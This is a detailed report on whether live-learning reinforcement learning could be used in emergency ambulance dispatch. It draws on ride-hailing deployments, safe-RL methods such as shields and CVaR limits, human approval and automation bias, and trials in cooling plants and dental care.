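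Azagirre and colleagues show that the values responded to a real change without anyone retraining the system. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the values climbed above those of the previous week, stayed higher for several days and then came back down.

Several design choices keep the values steady. Lyft builds each value as a weighted sum of simpler parts, such as the zone, the time of day and the type of vehicle, so a trip in one place also improves the estimates for similar places. The team decided against a neural network because it would not be transparent enough for such a critical system. Learning changes only the scores, not the matching algorithm or its constraints.

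### What Lyft gained

Lyft tested the system in 2021 with a switchback trial, turning it on and off over blocks of time for a month in all its regions. The comparison was with its existing matching algorithm, which did not use reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Change with live learning |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Completed rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
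| Revenue | More than $30 million extra a year |

The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models, which scale up the trial's results. Lyft introduced the system in all its markets in late 2021, and Azagirre and colleagues estimate that it lets drivers serve millions more riders a year.

These are substantial gains over an algorithm that Lyft had been refining for years. But the new system both took account of where each trip would leave the driver and kept updating its estimates, and the trial measured the two changes together. A system that recalculated the same kind of estimates once a week might have achieved most of the improvement or only a little of it.

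The team also had to run live trials of versions that were not good enough. An early version ignored some complications of the real market and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. According to Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023), the team spent more than a year refining the algorithm before it beat the old one on every important measure. Sébastien Martin, one of its developers, said of such systems that "you give away a lot of control". He also said that if the pricing team runs an experiment while the matching algorithm is changing itself, it becomes hard to tell which caused the result. An ambulance service that tried new shift patterns alongside a live learner would have the same difficulty.

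### DiDi's changed update

DiDi's system also learns a value for each location and uses these values to match drivers with riders. It makes matches every two seconds and updates the values every ten (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*). It learns on-policy, meaning from the matches its current values produce, and the values don't need to be trained on historical data first.

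Many of DiDi's matches fall through because the driver or the rider cancels. Waiting to see which trips really happen would require a fast and reliable stream of feedback, which was hard to build. The system therefore updates its values before the trip takes place, using p, the estimated probability that the trip will be completed:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[p\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s) - V(s)\right]$$

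For example, suppose a driver in a zone worth 100 receives a trip that pays 20 and ends in a zone worth 90. Without discounting, the driver's prospects are worth 110 if the trip is completed and 100 if it falls through. With an 80% chance of completion, the average is 108. A step size of 0.1 therefore moves the starting zone's value from 100 to 100.8. The ordinary update, which assumes the trip is completed, would move it to 101.

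The completion probability comes from a separate model trained on past trips. DiDi's live learner therefore learns partly from predictions, and if riders suddenly began cancelling more often, its value estimates would be wrong until somebody updated that model.

Other features dampen sudden swings. The system replaces each fare with a running average for the zone, so that a temporary promotion does not make a place look permanently valuable. It adjusts the step size for each location. It puts the fare, the change in location value and penalties such as pickup distance on a common scale, so that none of them dominates by accident.

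The values start at zero and need time to become useful. The best settings found in simulation shifted weight from the fare to the learned values as the day went on. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 in the morning to less than 0.01 by the end of the day. An emergency service could not accept a learning period every morning, so it would have to start from values learned earlier.

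DiDi tested a limited version of the system in five cities for two weeks, alternating every three hours with a standard method that does not look ahead. Driver income rose by 1.34% on average, weighted by the number of calls, but the results varied by city:

| City | Calls per day (approximate) | Driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 434,000 | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| I | 318,000 | +2.0% | +0.3% |
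| IV | 74,000 | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| V | 34,000 | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| VI | 14,000 | +0.1% | −1.1% |

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that sending the nearest driver already works well in smaller cities, where drivers and riders are sparse. The results there may also be partly due to chance, since the paper gives no margins of error for them. Either way, the pattern is discouraging for ambulances, because even City VI, which had the fewest calls, had about 40 times as many as Austin's ambulance service.

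DiDi made the system its main dispatch method in one large international market in December 2021. A comparison with other cities suggested that an undisclosed mix of performance measures improved by about 5.3%. The researchers warn that the system had run only briefly and that seasonal changes may have affected the estimate.

### Why these systems hardly explore

Neither company describes deliberate exploration in its deployed matching. DiDi designed one component that explores by trying different thresholds for ruling out matches likely to end in cancellation. It did not deploy that component at scale because its infrastructure could not easily supply the live performance figures the component needed.

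The systems can probably manage without deliberate exploration because passengers' trips provide much of it. Riders take drivers all over the city, including to places the system rates poorly, so it still gets data on what those places are worth. The system also has each trip's destination before it assigns a driver, so it can score a match it has never made.

Ambulances get less of this unplanned variety, because many of their jobs end at one of a few hospitals and the dispatch policy largely decides where they go next. If the policy never leaves a station empty, patients' journeys won't empty it either, and the service will not find out how well the neighbouring stations would have coped.

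### What companies achieve without live learning

Uber, which faces nearly the same matching problem, chose periodic retraining. In Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, its engineers explain that matching decisions affect real people and how they move around, so the algorithm's stability comes first. They say this makes both live learning and experiments challenging. Simulation was also difficult, because drivers and riders influence one another and their behaviour changes over time.

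Uber therefore trains a neural network each week on recent trips and idle periods, then uses its predicted values in live matching. Between updates, the system compares these predictions with what drivers actually earned and automatically relies on them less if they get worse. In switchback trials, driver earnings rose 0.52% and rider cancellations fell 2.2%. Uber now uses the method in over 400 cities. It may not keep to weekly training, since it is exploring real-time updates to deal with effects that appear hours after a match.

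*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company DoorDash also trains its policy away from the live service. The policy only adjusts how strongly the dispatch software favours fast delivery over having one courier carry several orders, and it can raise or lower that setting by at most 20%. To collect training data, the company tried random settings in only 0.5% of its regions at a time, in two rounds of about two days each.

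In a two-week switchback trial across about 4,000 regions, the frozen policy raised the share of combined orders by half a percentage point and saved couriers 1.3 seconds per delivery, without significantly changing delivery times. Wu, Hou and Xie acknowledge that such a policy stays reliable only while the market is reasonably stable, as Behdin and colleagues also point out. The trial was too short to show how quickly the policy would become unreliable.

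Lyft's gains look larger than Uber's, but the companies started from different algorithms in different markets, so their results can't settle the matter. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a DiDi simulation using real data from three cities. It included an older live learner and a neural network trained on historical data and then frozen. The figures show how much each raised driver income compared with matching for the shortest pickup distance:

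| City | Older live learner | Frozen network | DiDi's new live learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | +4.0% | +2.9% | +4.3% |
| II | +2.0% | +1.5% | +1.4% |
| III | +2.9% | +3.1% | +4.2% |

The new learner has several other improvements, so the older one gives a fairer idea of what live learning adds. The older learner beat the frozen network by about 1.1 and 0.4 percentage points in two cities and trailed it by 0.2 in the third. The simulation covered only three days in each city, and the two methods also represented values differently. Still, both methods achieved most of the improvement. Looking ahead seems to matter more in ride-hailing than learning live, and retraining the frozen network weekly would presumably narrow the gap further.

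### Does an emergency service have a reward it can trust?

A fare is a good reward for a ride-hailing company because the company knows it within minutes and earning fares is a large part of what it wants. An emergency service wants patients to recover and fires to do as little damage as possible, but it has no similarly quick and direct measure of those outcomes.

Response time comes closest. The service knows it as soon as the crew arrives, and measuring a difference takes few calls. Suppose two policies' average response times differ by a minute, and individual response times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A trial would need about 500 calls, which Austin receives in a day and a half, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

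But recorded response times often depend on the kind of button presses that proved unreliable in London. If one crew habitually reports its arrival a minute before reaching the address, a live learner will gradually start treating that crew as faster than it is. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty sensor can corrupt what an agent learns. Periodic retraining gives analysts a chance to find the error before it affects any dispatch.

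Survival is closer to the real aim but much harder to learn from. A patient may die in hospital weeks after the call, and the hospital's record is often not linked to the dispatch record. Survival also depends on the patient's age and illness, whether a bystander helped, and the treatment in hospital. The records can also be misleading, because if dispatchers send the nearest crews to the sickest patients, more patients may die after fast responses than after slow ones. An agent trained without data on how ill each patient was could then learn to treat speed as harmful.

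Even with perfect records, an improvement in survival would be hard to detect. If a better policy raised survival after cardiac arrest from 10% to 11%, a trial would need roughly 29,500 cases to detect the change by the same statistical standard as before. New York recorded about 2,000 calls for cardiac and respiratory arrest in a month of 2019, so even there the trial would take about 15 months. A learning agent's reward would contain the same noise, even though the agent doesn't run significance tests, and the city would keep changing while it learned.

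Behdin and colleagues suggest that when rewards arrive late, an agent can learn from the difference in value between one situation and the next. Lyft's system does this when it credits a trip with the value of its destination. A dispatch agent could use the same method to learn that leaving a district without ambulances leads to slow responses an hour later. It would not learn from this method alone how many lives are lost to those delays, because the values have to be based on observed survival at some point.

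A service could instead reward the agent with predicted survival, estimated by a medical model from the response time and the type of emergency. Each minute of delay would then count for more in the most urgent cases. But the agent would rely on a fixed model, much as DiDi's system relies on its predictions of cancellations. It could adapt quickly to new traffic or demand, while the assumed effect of response time on survival would change only when researchers revised the medical model.

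So emergency dispatch meets the condition set by Behdin and colleagues when the outcome is response time, provided the timestamps are sound, but not when the outcome is survival. Their case for live learning therefore does not extend to finding out which dispatches save lives.

### What one bad match costs

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews where companies have deployed reinforcement learning. The successful cases tend to involve frequent decisions, quick feedback and mistakes that are limited and reversible. Rawat found no confirmed deployment in healthcare, and attributes the absence of such fields partly to the difficulty of experimenting safely and the lack of fast, plentiful feedback. Azagirre and colleagues likewise describe live reinforcement learning as "mostly limited to games, simulations, or relatively low-risk applications".

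A dispatch mistake can add as many minutes in ride-hailing as in ambulance dispatch. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, Lyft sends the nearest driver, 2 minutes away, to the first rider, and a second rider then has to wait 10 minutes for the other driver. The opposite assignment would have taken 3 and 5 minutes, so the bad match adds 4 minutes to the total wait. Choosing the wrong unit in the original two-ambulance example also adds 4 minutes on average.

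Those minutes cause Lyft's riders some annoyance and perhaps a cancelled trip. A rider can try another company, and Lyft can offer a refund. Over millions of rides, many small improvements can make up for some bad matches. But a person in cardiac arrest usually has no second service to call, and shorter waits for other callers don't help that patient.

Most emergency calls are far less urgent than that. A four-minute delay for someone with a sprained ankle does little more harm than a late taxi, provided the dispatcher has judged the call correctly and the delay does not tie up a crew that somebody else needs. The objection to learning from live mistakes is therefore much weaker for these calls.

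## Can an agent explore safely when each trial is a real emergency?

Live trials can do callers little harm on average, but no safeguard can guarantee that a trial will never harm anyone, because every safeguard depends on something that may fail, such as a model of the city, an estimate of travel times or a dispatcher's attention. The live trials described below involved decisions such as how to cool a building or when to remind people to brush their teeth, where a mistake does little damage.

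### Why learning needs variation, and what it costs

An agent can learn the effect of a decision from outcomes only if somebody sometimes makes that decision. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose at random in a small share of cases. Suppose a service faces the original two-ambulance choice 1,000 times a day and picks a unit at random in 5% of cases. About 25 of those 50 random choices send unit 1, the worse unit. Each of those 25 adds 4 minutes of delay across the two calls, for a total of about 100 minutes a day.

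That is only 6 seconds per decision, but the delay falls on a few people:

| People affected by the 25 worse choices | Number a day | Change in each person's wait |
|---|---|---|
| First callers | 25 | 2 minutes shorter |
| Next callers, from zone A | 20 | 10 minutes longer |
| Next callers, from zone B | 5 | 10 minutes shorter |

About 20 people a day wait 14 minutes instead of 4, and none of them had called when the agent made its choice.

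In return, the service can discover that its estimates are out of date. When zone A's share of calls fell to 0.5 in the earlier example, the live learner's estimate for sending unit 1 was still 16 minutes, although the true figure was 13. With 25 trials a day, the average after one day would be about 13 minutes, with a standard error of 1. Switching to unit 1 would then save 2 minutes per decision, or about 2,000 minutes a day. Finding the change one day sooner would therefore save as much time as 20 days of trials lose.

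But counting calls by zone would reveal the same change without delaying anyone, so trials are justified only for effects that ordinary records can't show. Exploration is also slower in smaller services. At Austin's call volume, 25 such trials would take about three days, even if every call involved this choice.

### Who agreed to wait?

Emergency patients often can't consent to a trial beforehand, and waiting for relatives to decide can do harm. The usual solution, described by Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues (2026) in *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research*, is to enrol the patient at once and ask for consent later. Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, found that patients and relatives in a cardiac-arrest trial generally approved of this. Many countries allow it, but according to *Complex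 and alternate consent pathways in clinical trials*, Scottish law has no such exception for adults, and two UK emergency trials could not recruit there.

Deferred consent fits dispatch badly. A medical trial affects the enrolled patient, but a dispatch trial also affects the next caller, whom nobody can identify in advance. The service could ask that person afterwards for permission to use the data, but any delay in reaching them would already have happened. An agent may also run its trials without a person approving each one. Bird, Barocas and colleagues warn in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that such automatic experimentation has received too little attention, given its possible use in transport and healthcare.

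Supporters of trials reply that a fixed rule harms callers too, and nobody learns from it. In the example, a service that always sends the nearest unit adds 4,000 minutes of delay a day compared with the best policy, 40 times the delay the trials add. The research ethicist Michelle Meyer argues more generally in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without randomised tests, practices depend on the intuitions of whoever is in charge. In the talk *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) goes further and says that health systems often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

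The public may object to such trials. The paper behind the talk, also called *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants and reports that people object to such comparisons even when they accept similar, untested policies. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the statistics, and when they corrected the analysis for seven of the first paper's nine scenarios, the aversion disappeared. Government agencies may avoid trials even if the public accepts them. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to introduce an unproven programme everywhere than to phase it in so that researchers could study it.

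Meyer's argument is strongest when nobody knows which option is better. It is weaker when an agent sends a unit it rates 4 minutes worse, because the service already has a reason to prefer the other unit. A service could also train a better policy in a digital twin, which would improve on a fixed nearest-unit rule without experimenting on callers.

### Trying only near-equal choices

A service can limit trials to units whose estimated cost is close to the best. If ĉ(u) is the estimated total wait over both calls after sending unit u, the agent may try u only when:

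$$\hat{c}(u) \le \min_{v} \hat{c}(v) + \Delta$$

Here Δ is the largest estimated delay, in minutes, that the service will accept from a trial, and the minimum covers all available units. If every estimate is within e minutes of the truth, a trial adds at most Δ + 2e minutes on average, because the chosen unit may be e minutes slower than estimated and the best unit e minutes faster. With Δ = 1 and e = 0.5, a trial adds at most 2 minutes on average.

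In the original example, a one-minute margin would rule out unit 1, which looks 4 minutes slower. After the shift in demand, the estimate for unit 2 rises to 15 minutes while the estimate for unit 1 stays at 16. The gap is now within the margin, so the agent can try unit 1 and discover that it takes only 13 minutes. With a half-minute margin, the agent would never find this out. The margin therefore prevents the trials with the longest expected delays, but it can also leave the largest estimation errors uncorrected.

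It also limits only the average delay, not the delay for a particular person. A trial expected to add 1 minute of delay can still leave the next caller waiting 10 minutes longer. The service could exclude the most urgent calls from trials, but the call after a trial may be urgent.

### Forbidding dangerous decisions

A shield is a program that checks each decision and replaces any that breaks a safety rule. Some rules concern only the decision itself, such as "never send a basic crew alone to a cardiac arrest". The shield can enforce these with certainty as long as its data about the call and the crew are right. Other rules, such as "never leave a district without cover", concern what happens afterwards, so the shield must predict the effects of a decision to enforce them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty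 in power grids, where it is easy to limit a generator's setting but hard to ensure that the resulting voltages stay safe.

A classical shield guarantees that a system starting in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and that the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*). Both guarantees hold only within the assumed model of the system.

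Dispatch needs a weaker standard that accepts a small probability of a bad result. Several calls at once can leave a district uncovered whatever the dispatcher does, and a shield that blocked every decision with some chance of a bad result could block most of them. Common shields that accept some risk check decisions one at a time, and Heck and colleagues show that such checks give no guarantee about the whole sequence. If a shield allows any dispatch that adds at most a 0.1% risk of leaving an urgent call without an ambulance, the total risk after 100 such dispatches can be almost 10%.

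They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose the first call of a shift is equally likely to come from the north or the south. In each case, one of the possible dispatches is certain to leave a later call uncovered, and the service will accept this on at most half of its shifts. A policy that chooses that dispatch in only one of the two cases is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it in both is not. On any one shift, the shield can observe only one case, so it can't tell these policies apart. If it blocks the dispatch, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, but if it always allows it, it lets the unacceptable policy through.

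A safe shield therefore has to block some harmless decisions. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, their most cautious probabilistic shield allowed no more actions than the classical one. They also built shields that stay safe while allowing more actions as they process more records, but these can need a very large number of records.

A shield's model can come from past dispatches. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a margin of error η around each estimated probability:

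$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

N is the number of times the decision appears in the records, and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too narrow. The shield then uses the worst value within the margin. With δ at 5%, 400 records give a margin of 7 percentage points, and 4 records give a margin of 68. Guaranteeing the whole model requires a smaller δ for each probability, and therefore more data. Such a shield would block most rare dispatches, including the trials that would supply the missing data. The method also requires analysts to know which states are unsafe and which outcomes are possible.

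### Why can a limit on average harm permit a disaster?

With constrained optimisation, the agent maximises its usual reward while keeping a measure of harm below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d$$

Many methods subtract a penalty λ(E[C] − d) from the reward, where C could be the minutes of delay a policy adds to a call and d the most delay the service will accept on average. They raise λ while the average is above the limit. Su and colleagues classify this as a method that encourages safe behaviour without guaranteeing it. Because the penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, callers in a live service would already have waited too long.

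Even a policy that stays within the limit can be dangerous. Suppose the limit is an average of 1 extra minute per call:

| Effect on 100 calls | Average added delay | Average over the worst 10% | Average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every caller waits 0.9 minutes longer | 0.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| One caller waits 60 minutes longer | 0.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |

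Both policies pass, and the one that leaves somebody waiting an extra hour has the lower average.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard safe-learning algorithms in simulated robot navigation, with a harm limit of 25 per run. One algorithm kept its average harm to 19, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139. Across all the algorithms and tasks, the worst 10% averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, although most of these policies also broke the limit on average harm.

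A service can limit the average over the worst cases instead, a measure called conditional value at risk. For 100 calls sorted from the least to the most harm, the version for the worst 10% is:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

This did not always solve the problem. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints in navigation tasks with many hazards, the agents almost stopped doing their task before the worst runs became safe. But in some simulated running tasks, several methods made the worst runs safe without losing performance. The researchers suggest that this works when the agent has many ways to be both safe and effective. A stretched ambulance service has few such options, and it can't stop answering calls.

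The service must also decide what share of cases to examine. A limit of 10 minutes on the worst 10% would still allow the one-hour delay in the table. Examining only the worst 1% would catch it, but 1,000 calls contain just ten such cases. *BCPPO* (2026) similarly notes that rare events leave the agent with little data for estimating their cost.

### Changing the policy only when the data support it

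Safe policy improvement compares a new policy with the one already in use and requires that:

$$\Pr\left(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \zeta\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no more than ζ worse than the old one. If ζ is zero and δ is 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of producing a policy no worse than the old one.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes a version of safe policy improvement that departs from the old policy only where there are enough data. With a threshold of 100 records, the new policy could change how often it sends a unit with 400 recorded trips in a given situation, but it would have to copy the old policy for a unit with four. A tight guarantee usually needs a far higher threshold, and Galesloot and colleagues call the amount of data required "prohibitively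 large".

Another version accepts or rejects the new policy as a whole. Suppose the new policy saves an average of half a minute per call, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. After 400 calls, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range is a saving of 0.17 minutes, so the service adopts the policy. After 100 calls, the lower end is a loss of 0.16 minutes, so the service keeps the old one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports more than 2,000 tests of a method of this type on synthetic data. The method adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. A service that tested a new policy every week could still adopt two or three worse policies a year if every new policy were slightly worse than the current one.

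These guarantees assume that the city still behaves as it did when the service collected the data. They also concern average performance, so the old policy must already be safe. Galesloot and colleagues therefore combine safe policy improvement with a shield. In four small simulated benchmarks, the combination usually prevented unsafe policies and helped most when data were scarce.

### Can a dispatcher catch a bad trial?

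Clinicians generally want a person, not an AI, to make the final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (2026), a survey about AI support for doctors who assist ambulance crews remotely, participants consistently wrote that this should be the doctor in every case. In dispatch, the agent would propose a unit, which would be sent only after a dispatcher approved it.

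Approval guarantees only that somebody had a chance to stop the decision. People tend to accept a computer's advice without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how clinicians may ignore contrary evidence and even reverse a correct decision, a particular concern when they are short of time or have heavy workloads. Less experienced staff may be more vulnerable. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a mammography study in which inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions.

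Emergency dispatchers often work under time pressure. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024) reports that Norwegian dispatchers felt they had to keep calls short, partly because their centres must answer 90% of calls within 10 seconds. They also had less time to ask colleagues for advice. Checking 1,000 recommendations a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours of staff time.

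A dispatcher who knows that the agent's suggestion is a trial will probably reject it if another unit looks better, but one who doesn't know can't really approve the trial. Rejections can also distort what the agent learns. If dispatchers mostly refuse trials during busy periods, the agent will collect most of its trial data in quiet periods, when sending the wrong unit matters less.

### Live learning in two cooling plants

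DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran one of the best-documented experiments in live learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controlled cooling plants at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was minus the energy used.

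The team had no accurate simulator, so it started with less than a year of records from the existing controller. That controller followed fixed rules and kept many settings almost constant. A neural network trained on these records learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and to ignore the settings. Its predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing settings. An ambulance log from a service that always sends the nearest unit could mislead an agent in the same way.

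The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the network's predictions with what engineers expected. They fixed part of it by giving the network fewer, better-chosen inputs. To teach it some of the remaining relationships, they trained it only on data from the agent's own live decisions. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data, but it was more uniform and, in this case, less useful.

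The agent retrained every day on the growing live record. It used an ensemble of ten networks to estimate its uncertainty. In 95% of decisions it chose the setting with the best predicted result after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5% it explored by choosing at random, with a strong preference for promising settings and a bonus for uncertainty.

There were 59 rules about the settings themselves, which the software could always enforce. Another 24 concerned later measurements, such as water temperature. The agent rejected a choice unless:

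$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

Here μ is the average prediction, σ is the disagreement between the networks and u is the limit. With a limit of 45°F, a prediction of 44.2 with a disagreement of 0.5 passes, but a prediction of 44.7 with the same disagreement fails. The agent could still break a limit when the predictions were wrong. It broke the limits about as often as the old controller did, partly because the team had set some of them too tightly.

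The old controller remained ready throughout. An operator had to flip a switch before the agent could take control, and either company could withdraw the agent at any time. The plant also returned to the old controller automatically if the agent broke a rule by too much or found no permitted action.

The agent and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The savings grew during the experiment at the site where they published results over time. They suggest that more data may have helped, but software fixes and cooler weather may also have contributed. They did not test a version of the agent that had stopped learning, so we can't tell how much of the savings came from continued learning.

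*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reported that learned cooling control performed worse in the field when conditions changed, and that simple assumptions about demand inflated savings in simulations.

### Live learning with consenting patients

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial of live learning on people, with much lower stakes than an emergency. The trial enrolled 79 dental patients in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024 and gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the agent decided whether to send a message encouraging the patient to brush well, and it updated its policy every Sunday.

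The agent explored by choosing at random whether to send each message, with a higher probability when it expected the message to help more. An ethics board had approved the consent procedures, and the researchers had registered the trial and set backup rules in advance. If the software failed to produce a schedule, the system sent each message with a probability of one half. A random backup is harmless for toothbrushing reminders, but an ambulance service would need a tested fallback rule.

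### Asking an expert when the estimates disagree

An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, designed a system that recommends treatments and keeps learning while in use. Five neural networks each estimate the value of every possible treatment. For each treatment a, the system divides the standard deviation σₐ of the five estimates by the size of their mean μₐ, then takes the largest result:

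$$\tilde{u} = \tanh\left(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a}{|\mu_a|}\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the score below 1. The system asks an expert whenever the score is above 0.2. If the five estimates for a treatment are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the score is about 0.07 and the system goes ahead, as long as the networks also agree about the other treatments. If the estimates are 6, 8, 9, 13 and 14, the score is about 0.33 and it asks the expert. Separate fixed rules check vital signs and look for unsafe drug combinations before any treatment goes ahead.

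Qin and colleagues tested the design only on computer-generated patients, with a simulated expert. Partway through, they made the incoming patients about 20 years older to test how the system handled the change. It queried the expert on 13% of steps, compared with 15% for a standard single-network method. All the methods had a perfect safety score, but the same fixed rules both blocked unsafe treatments and determined the score, so it cannot show whether querying the expert made patients safer. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the accuracy of their simulator.

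The score can miss errors because the five networks, like any ensemble, can agree on a wrong answer, and the system then doesn't ask a question. It can also lead to needless questions, because even a tiny disagreement triggers one when the average value is close to zero.

If the agent asked a dispatcher about 13% of its decisions, 1,000 decisions a day would mean about 130 questions, each needing an answer within seconds. The dispatcher would often know no better than the agent which ambulance the next caller will need.

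## Can a policy that keeps learning stay stable?

An agent that learns live can get worse even if it never explores, because an update to its estimates that improves one decision can make others worse. Researchers have found several ways to limit this problem, but they have tested them mostly on simulated robots and vehicles, and none of the tests below involved ambulances.

### When estimates feed on themselves

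Temporal difference learning adjusts each estimate toward a target based on another estimate. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so raising one estimate can also raise its target, and both can then keep rising.

Suppose an agent predicts *w* minutes of future delay for each busy ambulance, and *w* is 5. It keeps replaying an old record in which one ambulance was busy, nobody waited, and a moment later two were busy. The prediction for one busy ambulance is 5 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes. A step size of 0.1 raises *w* to 5.4, which raises the target too:

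$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

After 50 replays, *w* exceeds 230 minutes, although nobody in the record waited. Records of what happened next would correct this. If both ambulances then became free and nobody had waited, each replay of that step would cut *w* by 40%. The danger is therefore greatest when the stored records come from an old policy and leave out the situations that matter now.

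The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the targets and follows the main one slowly:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau w + (1-\tau)\,\bar{w}$$

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets τ to 0.005, so the target network needs about 140 updates to move halfway to a fixed main network. In the example, 50 replays would then raise *w* to about 10 minutes instead of 230. But *w* would still be rising, so the target network only slows the rise, which leaves time for better records to arrive.

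Noisy data make runaway estimates more likely. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents to control three simulated robots and added random errors to their observations. With the largest errors, the value estimates for a running four-legged robot diverged and training never recovered. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, normally includes target networks, so these do not always prevent divergence. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a common scale, prevented it more effectively.

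A dispatch service would easily notice a predicted delay of 230 minutes, but a rise from 5 minutes to 8 is harder to spot and could be enough to change which ambulance looks best.

### Forgetting the last flood

During quiet months, updates from ordinary calls change the same model parameters that encode how to respond to a flood. The agent can lose that skill without any sign until the next flood. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

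*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this forgetting with a simulated car that had to park in spaces at four different angles. Each agent practised one angle for 500,000 steps, then moved to the next. PPO, an algorithm that discards its experience after each round of updates, lost most of its skill at perpendicular parking once it began the second task. Drama, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, did too.

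Soft actor-critic kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. It stores only its last million steps and trains on a mixture of them, so the perpendicular records began to disappear at step 1 million.

The period such a memory covers depends on the dispatch system's call volume. A million records would cover about eight years in Austin, but little more than two days in DiDi's largest test city. If Austin stored only 100,000 records, it would lose those from each January's ice storms before the following winter.

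Stored records help only if the agent trains on them often enough. One flood day with 1,000 calls makes up 0.1% of a million records, so if training batches of 256 are drawn at random, only about one in four would contain a flood call. A service could keep such records permanently and reserve, say, 10% of every batch for them. When Nolle and colleagues mixed all four parking tasks throughout training, the agents did about as well on each task as agents trained only on that task.

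That method requires someone to know in advance which situations to include. The policy can also learn outdated lessons from old records, because a flood from ten years ago may involve hospitals that have since closed. A digital twin can help by replaying the old calls with today's roads and hospitals. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that storing past experience takes memory and can raise privacy concerns in fields such as healthcare.

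Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It helped only a little in the parking test. By the end of training, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without the method and 76 with its best settings.

PPO also limits the size of each update, yet the policy it trained lost what it had learned almost at once. Even if each update can change the probability of sending a certain unit by at most 2 percentage points, 30 updates can change it by 60. To prevent drift, a service would have to limit the change from a fixed reference policy instead of from the previous version.

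### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become slow to learn anything new, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp measure it by adding random offsets to a network's own predictions and training the network to match the result. Plasticity is the share of the error that it removes in a fixed number of steps:

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

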